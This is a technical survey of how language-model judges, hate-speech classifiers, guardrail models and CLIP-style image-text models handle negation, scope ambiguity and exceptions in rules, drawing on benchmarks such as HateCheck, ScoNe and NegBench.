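In SEQUOR, "yes" always means that the answer is good. In rubrics that also list faults, such as HealthBench's, "yes" can mean that the answer has a fault. For example, a rubric might subtract 8 points if an answer "fails to inform the user of the filing deadline". An answer that omits the deadline meets this criterion and should lose the points. If the judge takes "met" to mean "good", it will penalize an answer that gives the deadline instead, and the worse answer will score 8 points higher rather than 8 points lower.

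The legal benchmark *LexRubric* has many criteria of this type. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and a response's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets. One deducts 5 points if the response treats a man's refusal to return a misdelivered flying disc as fraud.

Like HealthBench's, the benchmark's grader prompt says that a good answer should receive "false" on a criterion that describes a fault. It also warns the judge that such a criterion may mention features of a good answer, and that these are not what to look for. The prompt ends by stating whether the criterion is negative, so the judge doesn't have to infer this from the wording.

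It isn't clear how well these instructions work. The judge agreed with legal experts on 79% of individual criteria, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.59, but these figures combine criteria for merits and faults. Three other judges ranked the tested models in almost the same order. This is weak evidence that the instructions work, because judges that all made the same sign errors could also produce matching rankings.

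Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence in *RubricHub*, where they trained a 14-billion-parameter model using a judge's scores as the reward. The model reached 66.2 on HealthBench when the rubrics contained only merits, and 63.2 when they also contained faults with penalties. The gap was smaller on a second medical benchmark, 75.3 against 74.2.

Li and colleagues think penalties harmed training because the judge was inaccurate on negative criteria, and they cite earlier work on HealthBench. Their experiment didn't measure that accuracy, and penalties could also have harmed training in other ways, for instance by making the model too cautious. They decided to use only positive criteria, which avoids the problem but doesn't show how large it is.

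### Hate speech that contains "not"

*HATECHECK* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) uses 3,728 short texts to test 29 abilities of hate-speech detectors, including whether they can handle negation in the text they are judging. One set of 140 texts expresses hate by negating something positive, as in "[group] lives do not matter", while another set of 133 rejects hate by negating something hateful, as in "No [group] deserves to die". Only the first set should be flagged as hateful, so a detector that treats every negation as harmless, or every negation as hostile, will fail one of the sets.

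They tested two classifiers based on BERT and two commercial systems. The table gives the accuracy of each on the two sets.

| System (2020) | "Lives do not matter" (hateful) | "No one deserves to die" (not hateful) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First BERT classifier | 85.0% | 12.8% | 49% |
| Second BERT classifier | 60.7% | 12.0% | 36% |
| Perspective (Google Jigsaw) | 96.4% | 3.8% | 50% |
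| SiftNinja (Two Hat) | 2.9% | 96.2% | 50% |

None of the systems did meaningfully better than the 50% average that a system would get by giving every text the same verdict. SiftNinja's 96.2% doesn't show that it understands negation, because it passed nearly everything, including most plain statements such as "I hate [group]". The other three systems flagged most texts in both sets.

Röttger and colleagues concluded that all the systems were too sensitive to particular keywords. A system that reacts to a group's name near a word like "die" will flag a sentence that defends the group as readily as one that attacks it. Ignoring "not" doesn't explain the errors well, because it would turn "lives do not matter" into the harmless "lives matter", yet Perspective flagged almost all of these texts.

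#### How current models do

Current models score far higher on the test as a whole. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) reports macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and non-hateful texts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 0.976 and GPT-5.6 Luna 0.974. Jev, a commercial model that selects from a fixed list of answers, scored 0.960 at about 3% of Sol's cost. CoPE, a 9-billion-parameter model trained to apply written moderation policies, scored 0.936.

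Paschalides and colleagues don't report results for the two negation sets separately. A model that misjudged all 133 texts in the set with sentences like "No [group] deserves to die", but got everything else right, would still score 0.957 overall. Jev scored 0.960, so it could have misjudged nearly all of those texts.

The overall scores do rule that out for the OpenAI models. Even if all of Sol's errors fell on this set, it misjudged at most 77 of the 133 texts, so its accuracy was at least 42%. The same calculation gives at least 38% for Luna. The three systems that flagged most of the hateful negations in 2020 scored between 4% and 13%. Sol and Luna probably scored much higher than their minimums, since all their errors are unlikely to fall on one type of text.

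The models' instructions also stated that "genuinely negated abuse" does not count as abuse, so the scores don't show how the models would do under a policy that didn't mention negation. Some of the models may have seen HateCheck in training, since it has been public for years.

#### Precision and recall on real posts

Everyday posts are harder to judge than purpose-written ones. On HateXplain, a collection of posts from Twitter and the social network Gab, Luna's recall (the share of hateful posts it flagged) was 94%, but its precision (the share of flagged posts that were hateful) was only 49%. The test set had 594 hateful posts and 1,330 others, so Luna missed about 36 hateful posts and wrongly flagged about 580 others. Sol had a recall of 78% and a precision of 64%, so it missed about 130 and wrongly flagged about 260. A moderator's choice between them would depend on whether missed posts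 or wrong flags matter more.

Negation is probably not the main cause of these errors. The models had the most trouble distinguishing hateful language from merely offensive language, and Sol labelled 42% of offensive posts as hate. Some of these verdicts may be defensible, because HateXplain's annotator instructions were never published and Paschalides and colleagues had to borrow a definition from related work.

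Giving a model the written definition didn't reliably increase its agreement with the human labels. Across 28 comparisons of a model with and without the definition, agreement rose significantly in eight, fell significantly in eight and did not clearly change in the rest. Even CoPE agreed less with the labels on three of the four datasets when it had the definition. A model may follow a written rule and still disagree with people who labelled the data under a different understanding of it, so these results don't show that the models misapplied the rule.

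### What separates strong judges from weak ones

Larger models make better judges, up to a point. Li and colleagues compared judges with human graders on 940 criteria and found a kappa of 0.58 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.74 for a 30-billion-parameter one. Judges with up to 235 billion parameters reached at most 0.80. In Elkins and Chun's audit, the five models most sensitive to wording were the four small open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku had a sensitivity index of 0.71, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash both scored 0.18. All these indices rely on the agree/disagree formula, which was least accurate for the small open models.

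Reasoning before the verdict also seems to help. The index for Grok 4.1 was 0.47 without reasoning and 0.20 with it. Among Canaverde and colleagues' judges, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B mistook compliance for a violation less often than the standard version (11.9% against 15.1%), but it missed almost as many violations.

Specialised training can make up for some of the difference in size. CoPE scored 0.936 on HateCheck, while Bespoke-Nimble, another 9-billion-parameter model but trained for general decisions, scored 0.780. The two have different base models, so training may not explain the whole gap. Narrow training can also hurt performance. A small classifier trained on social media comments from another dataset scored 0.273 on HateCheck, worse than several models with no training on hate speech.

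Splitting the rule into simpler questions did not significantly improve any of the ten models on HateCheck, and it made three of them worse. Paschalides and colleagues asked each model separately whether a text targeted a protected group and whether it was abusive, then combined the answers with a fixed rule. Decider, a 2-billion-parameter model, caught 17% of hateful texts this way, down from 76%, because a wrong "no" to either question let a hateful text through.

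## What exactly does a "do not" rule forbid, and which reading do models choose?

A rule such as "do not rob the store" has one clear meaning, but many rules that an operator might write have two or more. An evaluator can understand every word of such a rule and still enforce a meaning that nobody intended. This is a failure at the first of the four steps of enforcement, working out what the rule forbids.

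When a "do not" rule has more than one reading, the cause is usually the scope of "not", meaning the part of the sentence it negates. Grammar often settles the scope, but in some sentences the reader also has to consider meaning and context, as Kletz, Candito and Amsili point out in *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models* (2024).

### "And" after "not"

Take the rule "do not send the report and the password to contractors". Let A stand for sending the report to a contractor and B for sending the password. The rule could forbid only the combination:

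not-(A and B)

Or it could forbid each item:

(not A) and (not B)

There are four possible cases, and the two readings disagree about the two in which the agent sends only one item.

| What the agent sends | Rule forbids the combination | Rule forbids each item |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | Complies | Complies |
| Report only | Complies | Violation |
| Password only | Complies | Violation |
| Both | Violation | Violation |

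If the operator meant to forbid each item, an evaluator that checks only for the combination will pass an agent that leaks only the password. If the operator meant to forbid the combination, an evaluator that forbids each item will raise a false alarm when the agent sends only the report. A test that covers only cases where the agent sends neither item or both can't show which reading an evaluator uses.

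Both meanings are plausible. If the password opens the report, the operator may only want to keep the two apart, but if it opens the payroll system, each item is probably confidential on its own. Under the combination reading, an agent that emails the report on Monday and the password on Tuesday has sent both, but an evaluator that checks one email at a time will pass each email.

### A rule that people read differently

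The U.S. Supreme Court settled a dispute about the same construction in *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024). A federal law lets judges go below the minimum sentence for some drug offences if, among other conditions, the defendant "does not have" three things: more than four criminal-history points, a prior three-point offence, and a prior two-point violent offence. Mark Pulsifer had the first two but not the third. He argued that only having all three would disqualify him, while the government argued that any one was enough. Appeals courts had split four to three, and the justices sided with the government six to three.

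The majority accepted that both readings were grammatical and chose between them based on what each rule was about. "Don't drink and drive" forbids a combination, because the two activities are usually dangerous only together. "Don't eat, drink, and smoke" before surgery forbids each activity, because each can do harm alone. In the sentencing law, the combination reading would have made the first item redundant, since anyone with a three-point and a two-point offence already has more than four points. The opinion also cites a contract-drafting manual on "Acme shall not notify Able and Baker", which is much like the rule about the report and the password. According to the manual, the more natural meaning is that Acme may notify neither.

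Writing "or" instead of "and" doesn't always help. The majority gives the example of a chef who orders food if the restaurant "does not have meat, produce, or bread". The chef probably orders when any one runs out, not only when all three are gone.

Before the ruling, Tobia, Egbert and Lee (2023) studied the sentencing law in *Triangulating Ordinary Meaning* by searching collections of ordinary and legal writing and surveying 300 Americans. They found the wording ambiguous, with some support for the combination reading, which the Court later rejected. An evaluator that imitates ordinary readers might therefore disagree with one that imitates the Court.

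Translation can also change what a rule forbids. *Conjunction Meets Negation* (Szabolcsi and Haddican, 2004) reports that speakers of Hungarian, Russian, Serbian, Italian and Japanese naturally understand a negated phrase like "the report and the password" only as "neither". A literal translation from English could therefore forbid more than the operator intended.

When competent readers disagree like this, no single verdict on the "report only" case is correct, and a benchmark that accepts only one will count a defensible answer as an error. The operator can remove the ambiguity by writing "send neither the report nor the password" or "do not send both".

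### Permission, groups and reasons

Other ambiguities and near-confusions involve permission. Logicians write OA for "A is obligatory", PA for "A is permitted" and ¬ for "not". *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning about obligation and permission, sets out two equivalences:

must not do A: ¬PA, which is equivalent to O¬A

need not do A: ¬OA, which is equivalent to P¬A

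The rule "you must not copy the client on the email" forbids copying, whereas "you need not copy the client on the email" leaves the choice open. An evaluator that treats "need not" as "must not" will raise a false alarm every time an agent copies the client, and one that makes the opposite mistake will miss every violation.

"All staff may not enter" has at least three readings:

- No member of staff has permission to enter: for every x, ¬P(x enters).
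- Not every member of staff has permission: ¬(for every x, P(x enters)).
- The staff may not all go in: ¬P(every x enters).

Under the first reading, a receptionist who walks in violates the rule. Under the second, the evaluator needs a list of who has permission. Under the third, which would suit a room with a capacity limit, there is no violation unless everyone else goes in too. An evaluator that adopts the third reading when the operator meant the first will pass almost every violation, and one that makes the opposite mistake will flag people who did nothing wrong.

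"Do not delete files because they are old" has the same structure as "Kim did not go to the party because Bob was there", an example from Kletz and colleagues. If "not" applies only to the deletion, the rule protects the files and gives their age as the reason, perhaps because they are historical records. If it also applies to the "because" clause, the rule forbids deleting files because of their age but allows deleting them for other reasons. An agent that deletes an old file because it contains a virus breaks the rule on the first reading but not on the second.

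If the operator only objected to age as a reason, an evaluator that applies the protective version would wrongly flag that deletion. The reverse mistake would let an agent destroy historical records. The version about reasons is also harder to check because a log of commands may not show why the agent deleted the file.

### Early tests of nested negation

*ScoNe* (She, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could tell which part of a sentence a negation affects, by asking them whether one sentence implied another. "The cowboy fell off a horse" doesn't imply that he fell off a racehorse, but "the cowboy did not fall off a horse" does imply that he did not fall off a racehorse, so the negation changes the answer. In "The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse", the negation doesn't apply to the fall, so it doesn't change the answer. Two negations that both apply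 cancel out, as in "There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse".

Each of the 1,202 sets had six versions. The table gives the best results for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. The model received worked examples and reasoned before answering. The last column shows what a model would score if it ignored every negation.

| Negations in the sentence | InstructGPT | Ignoring negation |
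| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99% | 100% |
| One, which doesn't matter | 97% | 100% |
| Two, neither of which matters | 98% | 100% |
| Two, which cancel out | 89% | 100% |
| One, which matters | 69% | 0% |
| One that matters and one that doesn't | 43% | 0% |

InstructGPT's overall accuracy of 82% hid these failures, because even a model that ignored negation would score about 67%. She et al. describe its errors as similar to those of such a model. The resemblance is only partial, since InstructGPT got 69% of the cases with one relevant negation right. Adding an irrelevant "not" elsewhere in the sentence evidently made the task harder, as accuracy was then 43%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

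The same model did far better when it had to continue a short story. One story introduces Glen as "not a fan of learning math", and another begins "Glen isn't just a fan of learning math, he's obsessive". In both, his school requires calculus. InstructGPT wrote a coherent continuation for 92% of the stories without worked examples and 95% with them. Its trouble with the sentence pairs therefore came at least partly from the format of the question.

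In another early experiment, Kletz and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a sentence contained "not" from the internal representation of a single other word in BERT or RoBERTa, a similar model. The classifiers were right 72% to 77% of the time, and did slightly better with words inside the scope of "not" than with words outside it at the same distance from "not". However, a word's representation also carried more information about other words in the same clause, so the models may only have tracked clause boundaries. That wouldn't be enough to interpret a rule like the one about old files, where the question is whether "not" applies beyond its own clause.

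### Which reading models prefer

Many negation tests, including the one by Yoon and colleagues, exclude ambiguous sentences, so they don't show how models choose between readings. Studies of quantifiers (words such as "all", "every" and "a") address that choice.

In *Scope Ambiguities in Large Language Models*, Kamath, Schuster and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 models sentences with two possible interpretations and asked which interpretation was more likely. The first set had 153 sentences, mostly from logic puzzles in law-school admission tests. A larger set had 837, of which 22% combined a quantifier with a negation, as in "I didn't pass all of my exams".

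Some models chose the majority's preferred reading more than 90% of the time. People taking the same test did so 90% of the time on the first set. The smallest Llama 2 model scored 58% on that set, and 67% when it was given only the two interpretations, without the ambiguous sentence. It evidently relied on which interpretation sounded more plausible in general.

The high scores apply to sentences with a strongly preferred reading. Kamath and colleagues dropped sentences on which fewer than 75% of people agreed, so the test gives little evidence about the rules most likely to cause disputes. But a second experiment suggested that the more capable models register both readings. "Bachi usually meets two professors" can refer to the same two each time or to a different pair, and each reading allows a different follow-up sentence. Several models' predictions about the follow-ups reflected this.

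Smaller models don't always favor the same readings as people. Fang, Li and Cong (2025), in *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs*, tested seven older models with between 82 million and 7 billion parameters. They paired each sentence with two short stories, one for each reading, and measured which story led the model to assign the sentence a higher probability.

For "Every child climbed a tree", most models, like people, preferred the reading in which each child climbed a different tree. For "A child climbed every tree", people prefer the reading in which one child climbed them all, but most models leaned towards different children climbing different trees. These models may have favoured the same scene in both cases, with little regard for word order. An evaluator that did this with a rule would enforce whichever reading described the more familiar situation.

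People also accept the less direct reading more readily in English than in Chinese. Only the two BERT models reproduced this difference at all consistently. So a model's preference in English is weak evidence of how it would read the same policy in another language.

### When the rules don't settle the answer

Even when the scope of "not" is clear, an evaluator needs a way to handle missing information. Suppose a robot must not drive through a locked gate, and it drives through gate A. The rulebook has one relevant line:

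1. Gate A is locked if gate B is not locked.

Nothing states that gate B is locked. Many rule-based computer systems treat anything they can't prove as false, an approach called negation as failure. They would conclude that gate B is not locked, so gate A must be locked and the robot broke the rule. An evaluator that doesn't treat "not stated" as false would have to answer that it can't tell.

Now add a second line:

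2. Gate B is locked if gate A is not locked.

Each gate's state now depends on the other's, and there are two consistent solutions, one with only A locked and one with only B locked. With three gates in a loop (A is locked if B is not, B if C is not, and C if A is not), there is no consistent solution. If A is locked, B is not, so C must be locked, which requires A to be unlocked. Starting with A unlocked also leads to a contradiction.

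Bao and colleagues used loops like these to test whether models could apply four established meanings of "not", which give different answers to the question "Is gate A locked?"

| Meaning of "not" | Two gates | Three gates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search for a proof and treat failure as false | The search never ends | The search never ends |
| Well-founded: leave unresolved loops undefined | Undefined | Undefined |
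| Credulous: accept what holds in at least one consistent solution | Yes | No |
| Skeptical: accept what holds in every consistent solution | No | Yes |

The answer in the bottom row is "yes" only because a claim about every solution is trivially true when there are no solutions. Under the well-founded meaning, the answer should be "undefined" whenever it depends on a loop like this and no other fact settles it. An evaluator limited to "pass" and "fail" cannot return "undefined".

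#### What the models did

The test used larger sets of rules than these examples. The strongest open model, Qwen2.5-coder 32B, scored between 59% and 74% depending on the meaning, and the weakest, Llama 3 8B, scored between 31% and 67%. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100%. OpenAI's o4-mini was nearly perfect on three meanings but scored 81% on the well-founded one, because it correctly labelled loops as undefined but treated whatever depended on them as false.

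The two weaker open models could follow the rules when the choice of meaning made no difference. Llama 3 8B scored 78% and DeepSeek-R1 32B scored 81% on rule sets where all four meanings gave the same answer, but they scored only 30% to 52% where the answers differed. Adding more rules didn't make the task systematically harder.

When the right answer was "undefined", Llama answered a definite "yes" or "no" 74% of the time and DeepSeek 71%. DeepSeek had concluded "undefined" in its written reasoning in about 80% of these cases, so its final answer often contradicted its reasoning. Some correct answers were accidental. On 30 rule sets with no consistent solution, Llama gave the right skeptical answer for 25 but the right credulous answer for only two. Bao and colleagues found that Llama never stated in its reasoning for those 25 answers that no solution existed.

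Rule order should make no difference in these problems, but when Bao and colleagues put the same rules in four different orders, the open models changed their answer in 54% to 67% of cases. The rate was 15% for o4-mini, 1% for Claude Sonnet 5 and zero for GPT-5.6 Sol. An operator using one of the open models as an evaluator could change its verdicts just by rearranging a policy document.

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also agreed with each other on all 120 rule sets when the prompt didn't specify a meaning. They gave a definite answer only if there was at least one consistent solution and all such solutions led to the same answer. Otherwise, they answered that they couldn't determine the result. This is a sensible default for an evaluator that can refer cases to a person, but it matches none of the four meanings, so an operator who needs a particular one has to state it.

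#### What a solver changed

Bao and colleagues then had the open models translate 44 rule sets into a formal language and left the reasoning to a solver, which is software that computes what follows from formal rules. Under the well-founded meaning, accuracy rose from 59% to 95% for Qwen, from 62% to 89% for DeepSeek and from 49% to 74% for Llama. These figures exclude responses without a usable answer. If those responses are counted as errors, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 45% to 77%.

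Prompting the models to work out whether each proposition was true before answering helped less, raising Qwen's score to 82% and the other two models' scores by 7 and 13 points. Training a small Gemma model on correct solutions raised its score from 41% to 91% on rules in the same narrative style, but didn't improve its score on the same problems in abstract wording.

A solver can't resolve an ambiguous sentence. If the model translates "do not send the report and the password" as a ban on the combination, the solver will apply that ban correctly and pass an agent that leaks only the password. The rules in this test avoided the problem because each "not" applied to a single proposition.

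### Exceptions in written policies

Real policies have many exceptions, which often contain a hidden negation. "Do not share customer records unless the customer has agreed in writing" means that sharing is a violation if the customer has *not* agreed in writing. Bao and colleagues told their models to translate "unless" this way. An evaluator that overlooks the exception will flag an agent that has the customer's written agreement. One that applies it too broadly will pass an agent that has only verbal agreement, or written agreement to share a different record.

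If no agreement appears in the log, an evaluator that treats "not stated" as false will flag the agent, even though the signed form may be in another system. That rule may be the safest policy for customer records, but it will produce false alarms wherever record-keeping is poor.

Exceptions can be ambiguous in scope, too. In "do not share addresses or medical records without consent", consent probably makes it acceptable to share either, but an operator might have meant to ban sharing addresses altogether. An exception also gives permission without creating a duty. "Do not delete logs unless they are over 90 days old" doesn't require anyone to delete old logs, so an evaluator that flags an agent for keeping them is treating a permission as an obligation.

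A model that handles "not" correctly may still misread "except". *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, 2025) classifies exclusion words such as "besides" separately from "no" and "not". Tests that contain only "not" therefore omit a common way of limiting a prohibition.

Guardrail models can now apply many policies that they didn't see in training. In *AdaGuard*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to check each user request against a list of written policies. On requests from 20 categories held out of training, the model's F1 was 86.6% without reasoning and 88.2% with it. Gemma 4 26B, a general-purpose model, reached 88.8%. Llama Guard 3, which learned a fixed set of safety categories, reached 73.7%.

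More reasoning didn't always help. The F1 of gpt-oss-safeguard fell from 86.7% at its lowest reasoning setting to 77.7% at its highest.

Kazemi Rad and colleagues graded their model's reasoning partly on whether it recognised and applied exceptions. The F1 scores don't isolate this ability because they combine policies with and without exceptions. The scores also count only one verdict per request across all the policies listed with it, so a model could get credit for flagging the right request under the wrong policy.

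Indirect evidence suggests that models use the finer details of a policy. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave vision-language models moderation policies at several levels of detail and asked them to judge posts from the social network Bluesky. On randomly chosen posts, detailed rules made every model flag less, and flagging rates moved closer to those of human annotators. This could be because the models applied the policies' limits and exceptions, or because longer instructions made them more reluctant to flag anything. Similar flagging rates also don't show that the models and the annotators flagged the same posts.

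## Why do image-text matching models confuse "no X" with "X"?

CLIP and similar image-text matching models compress a whole rule into one vector before comparing it with a picture, whereas a guardrail model reads a policy word by word. The vector for "no dog" is usually close to the vector for "dog", so a picture of a dog scores high on both.

### How CLIP scores a picture

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which output vectors in the same space. The score of an image I against a text T is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, f(I) and g(T):

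score(I, T) = f(I) · g(T) / (‖f(I)‖ × ‖g(T)‖)

A score of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, 0 that they are perpendicular and −1 that they are opposite.

The encoders learn from pictures paired with captions. Training takes a large batch of pairs (32,768 for the original CLIP), scores every picture against every caption, and adjusts the encoders so that true pairs score high and all other combinations score low. For picture i, the quantity to minimise is:

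loss = −log( e^(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j e^(s_ij / τ) )

Here s_ij is the score of picture i with caption j, and the constant τ sets how much weight goes to wrong captions that score close to the right one. A symmetric term does the same for each caption against all the pictures.

A two-dimensional example shows how this confusion arises. Suppose the vector for "a dog" points at 0°, the one for "no dog" at 20° and the one for "a cat" at 90°.

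| | "a dog" (0°) | "no dog" (20°) | "a cat" (90°) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picture of a dog (5°) | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.09 |
| Picture of a cat (80°) | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

A search for "no dog" ranks the dog picture above the cat picture. An evaluator that passes every picture scoring above 0.8 on the rule "no dog" would pass the dog and fail the cat. The cat would rank first only if "no dog" lay beyond 42.5°, the midpoint between the two pictures. Real scores are closer together than in this example because image and text vectors occupy separate cones and their cosines fall in a narrow positive band (*ReCAST*, 2026).

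### NegBench

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduced NegBench, a test with 79,239 examples in 18 variations. Seven tasks use photographs, videos or synthetic pictures, and each task has a template wording and a paraphrased one. Four more tasks use chest X-rays. To make the negations plausible, Alhamoud and colleagues chose objects that are missing from a picture but often appear with what it shows, such as a fork in a kitchen scene.

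#### Finding a picture

In the retrieval tasks, the model searches a collection for the picture that fits a description, which partly states what the picture lacks. It succeeds if the right picture is among its top five results. On COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, CLIP succeeded with 54.8% of the original captions and 48.0% of the negated ones, a drop of 6.8 points. Two versions of CLIP trained on public data dropped by 7.6 and 7.7 points.

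The losses were much larger on pairs of synthetic pictures that differ by a single object. NegCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to notice differences such as word order, lost 23.0 points, and ConCLIP, a version trained specifically on negation, lost 18.0.

The rest of a caption often identifies the picture, so the small losses on COCO don't show that the models mostly understood the negation. Sammani and colleagues also found that other pictures in the collection can satisfy a negated caption and still count as wrong, so they had a multimodal judge check CLIP's top result instead. The result fitted the rest of the description in 47.2% of searches, and in 40.3% of all searches it also lacked the unwanted object. So when CLIP found the right kind of scene, the unwanted object was absent about 85% of the time. But one caption describes a skateboarder with no handbag in view. Few skate-park pictures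 contain a handbag, so a model could often get this right without taking "no" into account.

#### Choosing a caption

The multiple-choice tasks are harder to pass by luck, because the model must pick the correct caption for a picture from four options, and guessing is right only 25% of the time. Some captions say what is present, some only say what is absent, and some do both ("This image includes A but not B").

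*Negation Through Affirmation* (Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar, 2026) reports accuracy by the type of the correct caption. Its rerun of OpenAI's CLIP on COCO gave 39.3% overall, matching the 39% that Alhamoud and colleagues reported. COCO and VOC2007 are sets of photographs, and LAION-2B is a public training set.

| Model | Photographs | Affirmative | Negated | Mixed | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
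| CLIP (OpenAI) | COCO | 69.1% | 6.8% | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| CLIP (OpenAI) | VOC2007 | 82.6% | 3.3% | 59.0% | 38.7% |
| CLIP (LAION-2B) | COCO | 44.5% | 14.0% | 14.9% | 24.8% |
| CLIP (LAION-2B) | VOC2007 | 66.3% | 5.4% | 37.0% | 27.6% |
| NegCLIP | COCO | 49.2% | 13.9% | 16.3% | 26.8% |
| NegCLIP | VOC2007 | 70.5% | 4.6% | 42.3% | 30.2% |
| ConCLIP | COCO | 15.6% | 32.9% | 25.3% | 24.4% |
| ConCLIP | VOC2007 | 24.8% | 23.2% | 56.7% | 38.2% |

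Newer and larger models do no better. The large version of SigLIP 2, a more recent model family, scored 25.1% on COCO, about what guessing would give. It finds the right picture for 76.9% of ordinary COCO captions, against 54.8% for OpenAI's smaller CLIP. Getting better at matching pictures to descriptions evidently didn't make it better at negation.

#### Affirmation bias

Accuracy of 3% or 7% is far below guessing, so these models are making a systematic error. One NegBench picture shows a motorbike and no people. In brief, the options are:

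- no person is visible (correct);
- a person is visible but a motorbike is not;
- a person is visible;
- a motorbike is not visible.

A model that ignores "no" and "not" would treat these captions as "person", "person, motorbike", "person" and "motorbike". It would choose the last one, which denies what the picture shows. When the correct caption only denies something, it names only things that are absent from the picture, so this model would almost never choose it and would score close to 0%. CLIP's scores on these questions are also close to 0%.

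Alhamoud and colleagues call this affirmation bias. Models with this bias treat "no motorbike" as if it affirmed a motorbike. The name can mislead, because these models often choose negated captions. ConCLIP makes a different error. It gives nearly all negated captions the same vector, which shows that a caption is negative but not what it denies.

#### Simpler tests

A test with only two options resembles a rule check more closely. *Know "No" Better* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP on photographs of faces, each with two captions that differed only in whether they said the person had an attribute, such as wearing glasses, or didn't. Across 40 attributes, CLIP's balanced accuracy was 60.8%, where guessing gives 50%. The same model picks the right label out of 1,000 object categories 73.4% of the time.

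NegBench includes a similar comparison on X-rays. Two medical models first chose between two conditions, "Lung Opacity" and "Atelectasis", and then between "shows Lung Opacity" and "does not show Lung Opacity". Performance on the negated version was 15.8% lower for BioMedCLIP and 33.2% lower for CONCH.

### Why training doesn't teach "no"

Image captions rarely contain negation, because people usually describe what is visible and have little reason to list what isn't. Park and colleagues found negation words in 2.91 million of the 414 million captions (0.70%) in LAION-400M, a public training set for versions of CLIP. Many of these captions don't describe anything missing from the picture. For example, one attached to a picture of ribs reads "You will NOT fail with this technique".

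The training objective also does little to make the model learn from the negated captions in its training data. If a batch contains pictures of a dog on the grass, a plane at an airport and a plate of pasta, the words "dog", "plane" and "pasta" are enough to match each picture to its caption. The word "not" would matter only if the batch also contained a picture captioned "a dog not on the grass", and Sammani and colleagues point out that such pairs rarely occur together even in very large batches. At LAION-400M's rate of negation, a batch of 32,768 would contain about 230 negated captions, but hardly any would have an affirmative counterpart in the batch. A model can therefore reach a low loss by treating a caption as a bag of words, an unordered collection in which only the content words matter much.

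For some captions, the objective penalises the correct interpretation. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, give the example "An image without a turtle". The caption is true of nearly every picture in a batch, but the loss treats all pictures except the caption's own as mismatches and pushes their scores down. A model that correctly gave all the turtle-free pictures a high score would have a large loss. Adding more such captions wouldn't fix this unless the other pictures in the batch all contained turtles.

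The confusion may also arise because these models represent each image and each text as a single vector. Sammani and colleagues argue that comparing these vectors is an unreliable way to match text about negation, spatial relations or which colour belongs to which object. Cosine similarity compares the two vectors as wholes, without checking each claim in the text.

But a single vector can record that a sentence is negated. Alhamoud and colleagues wrote 24 affirmative and 24 negated captions for each of several objects and plotted their vectors. CLIP's vectors for the affirmative and negated captions overlapped. A Sentence Transformer, a text-only model that also outputs one vector per sentence, separated the two groups clearly, with one direction for the object and another for negation.

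Like the language models that Zhou and colleagues studied, CLIP's text encoder represents negation internally, but "not" has too little effect on the output. Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024), in *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, located parts of the encoder that process negation, and Sammani and colleagues could tell negated captions from affirmative ones with at least 99% accuracy using one of its middle layers.

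The image encoder does not seem to be the main obstacle. LLaVA, which combines a CLIP-type image encoder with a language model, did much better than the CLIP models on NegBench's multiple-choice questions.

### Can any single-vector model get this right?

Kang and colleagues argue that better training can't solve the problem, because the geometry makes a solution impossible. They state in their summary that no space of this kind can handle any two of the following at once: basic content, attribute binding (which property belongs to which object), spatial relations and negation. Their proofs cover only the pairs that include basic content.

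They assume a small world in which each object has one typical picture and one word, and encoders that place every vector as well as possible. Representing basic content means, for example, that a picture of a dog scores higher with "dog" than with "cat", and that a picture of a dog and a cat scores higher with "dog" than with "plane".

The proofs start by working out where a picture of two objects should go. It should be close to both objects and far from all the others. If the vectors for all the objects roughly cancel out when added together, the best place is midway between the two:

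picture of x and y = (picture of x + picture of y), rescaled to length 1

Attribute binding then fails. If a picture of a red car is represented by the car vector plus a little "red", a red car with a black ball gives car + ball + red + black, and so does a black car with a red ball.

#### Spatial relations

Spatial relations lead to a different conflict. Take three pictures of a cup and a plate:

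1. both are in the left half, with the cup to the left of the plate;
2. both are in the left half, with the cup to the right of the plate;
3. both are in the right half, with the cup to the left of the plate.

All three vectors share a large component for "cup and plate", plus a small component e for the layout. Picture 1 has its location in common with picture 2 and its arrangement in common with picture 3, so e₁ should be similar to both e₂ and e₃. Kang and colleagues place each picture as close as possible to the captions that fit it and as far as possible from those that don't. With t₁ and t₂ for the captions that put each object on the left, and t₃ for "cup left of plate", this gives:

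e₁ ∝ t₁ + t₂ + t₃

e₂ ∝ t₁ + t₂ − t₃

e₃ ∝ −t₁ − t₂ + t₃

But e₃ is exactly the opposite of e₂, so whatever similarity e₁ has to one, it has the reverse to the other.

#### Negation

For negation, Kang and colleagues set three conditions. Writing i for a picture's vector and t for a text's, they are:

- **t(dog) · t(no dog) < t(cat) · t(no dog).** "No dog" must be less similar to "dog" than to "cat".
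- **i(dog) · t(no dog) < i(dog) · t(cat).** A picture of a dog must score lower with "no dog" than with "cat".
- **t(dog) · t(cat) < t(no dog) · t(no cat).** "No dog" and "no cat" must be more similar than "dog" and "cat", because many pictures fit both negated texts.

The paper's supplement derives the contradiction as follows:

1. Spread M objects as evenly as possible. Every pair then has a cosine of −1/(M − 1), and all the vectors add up to zero.
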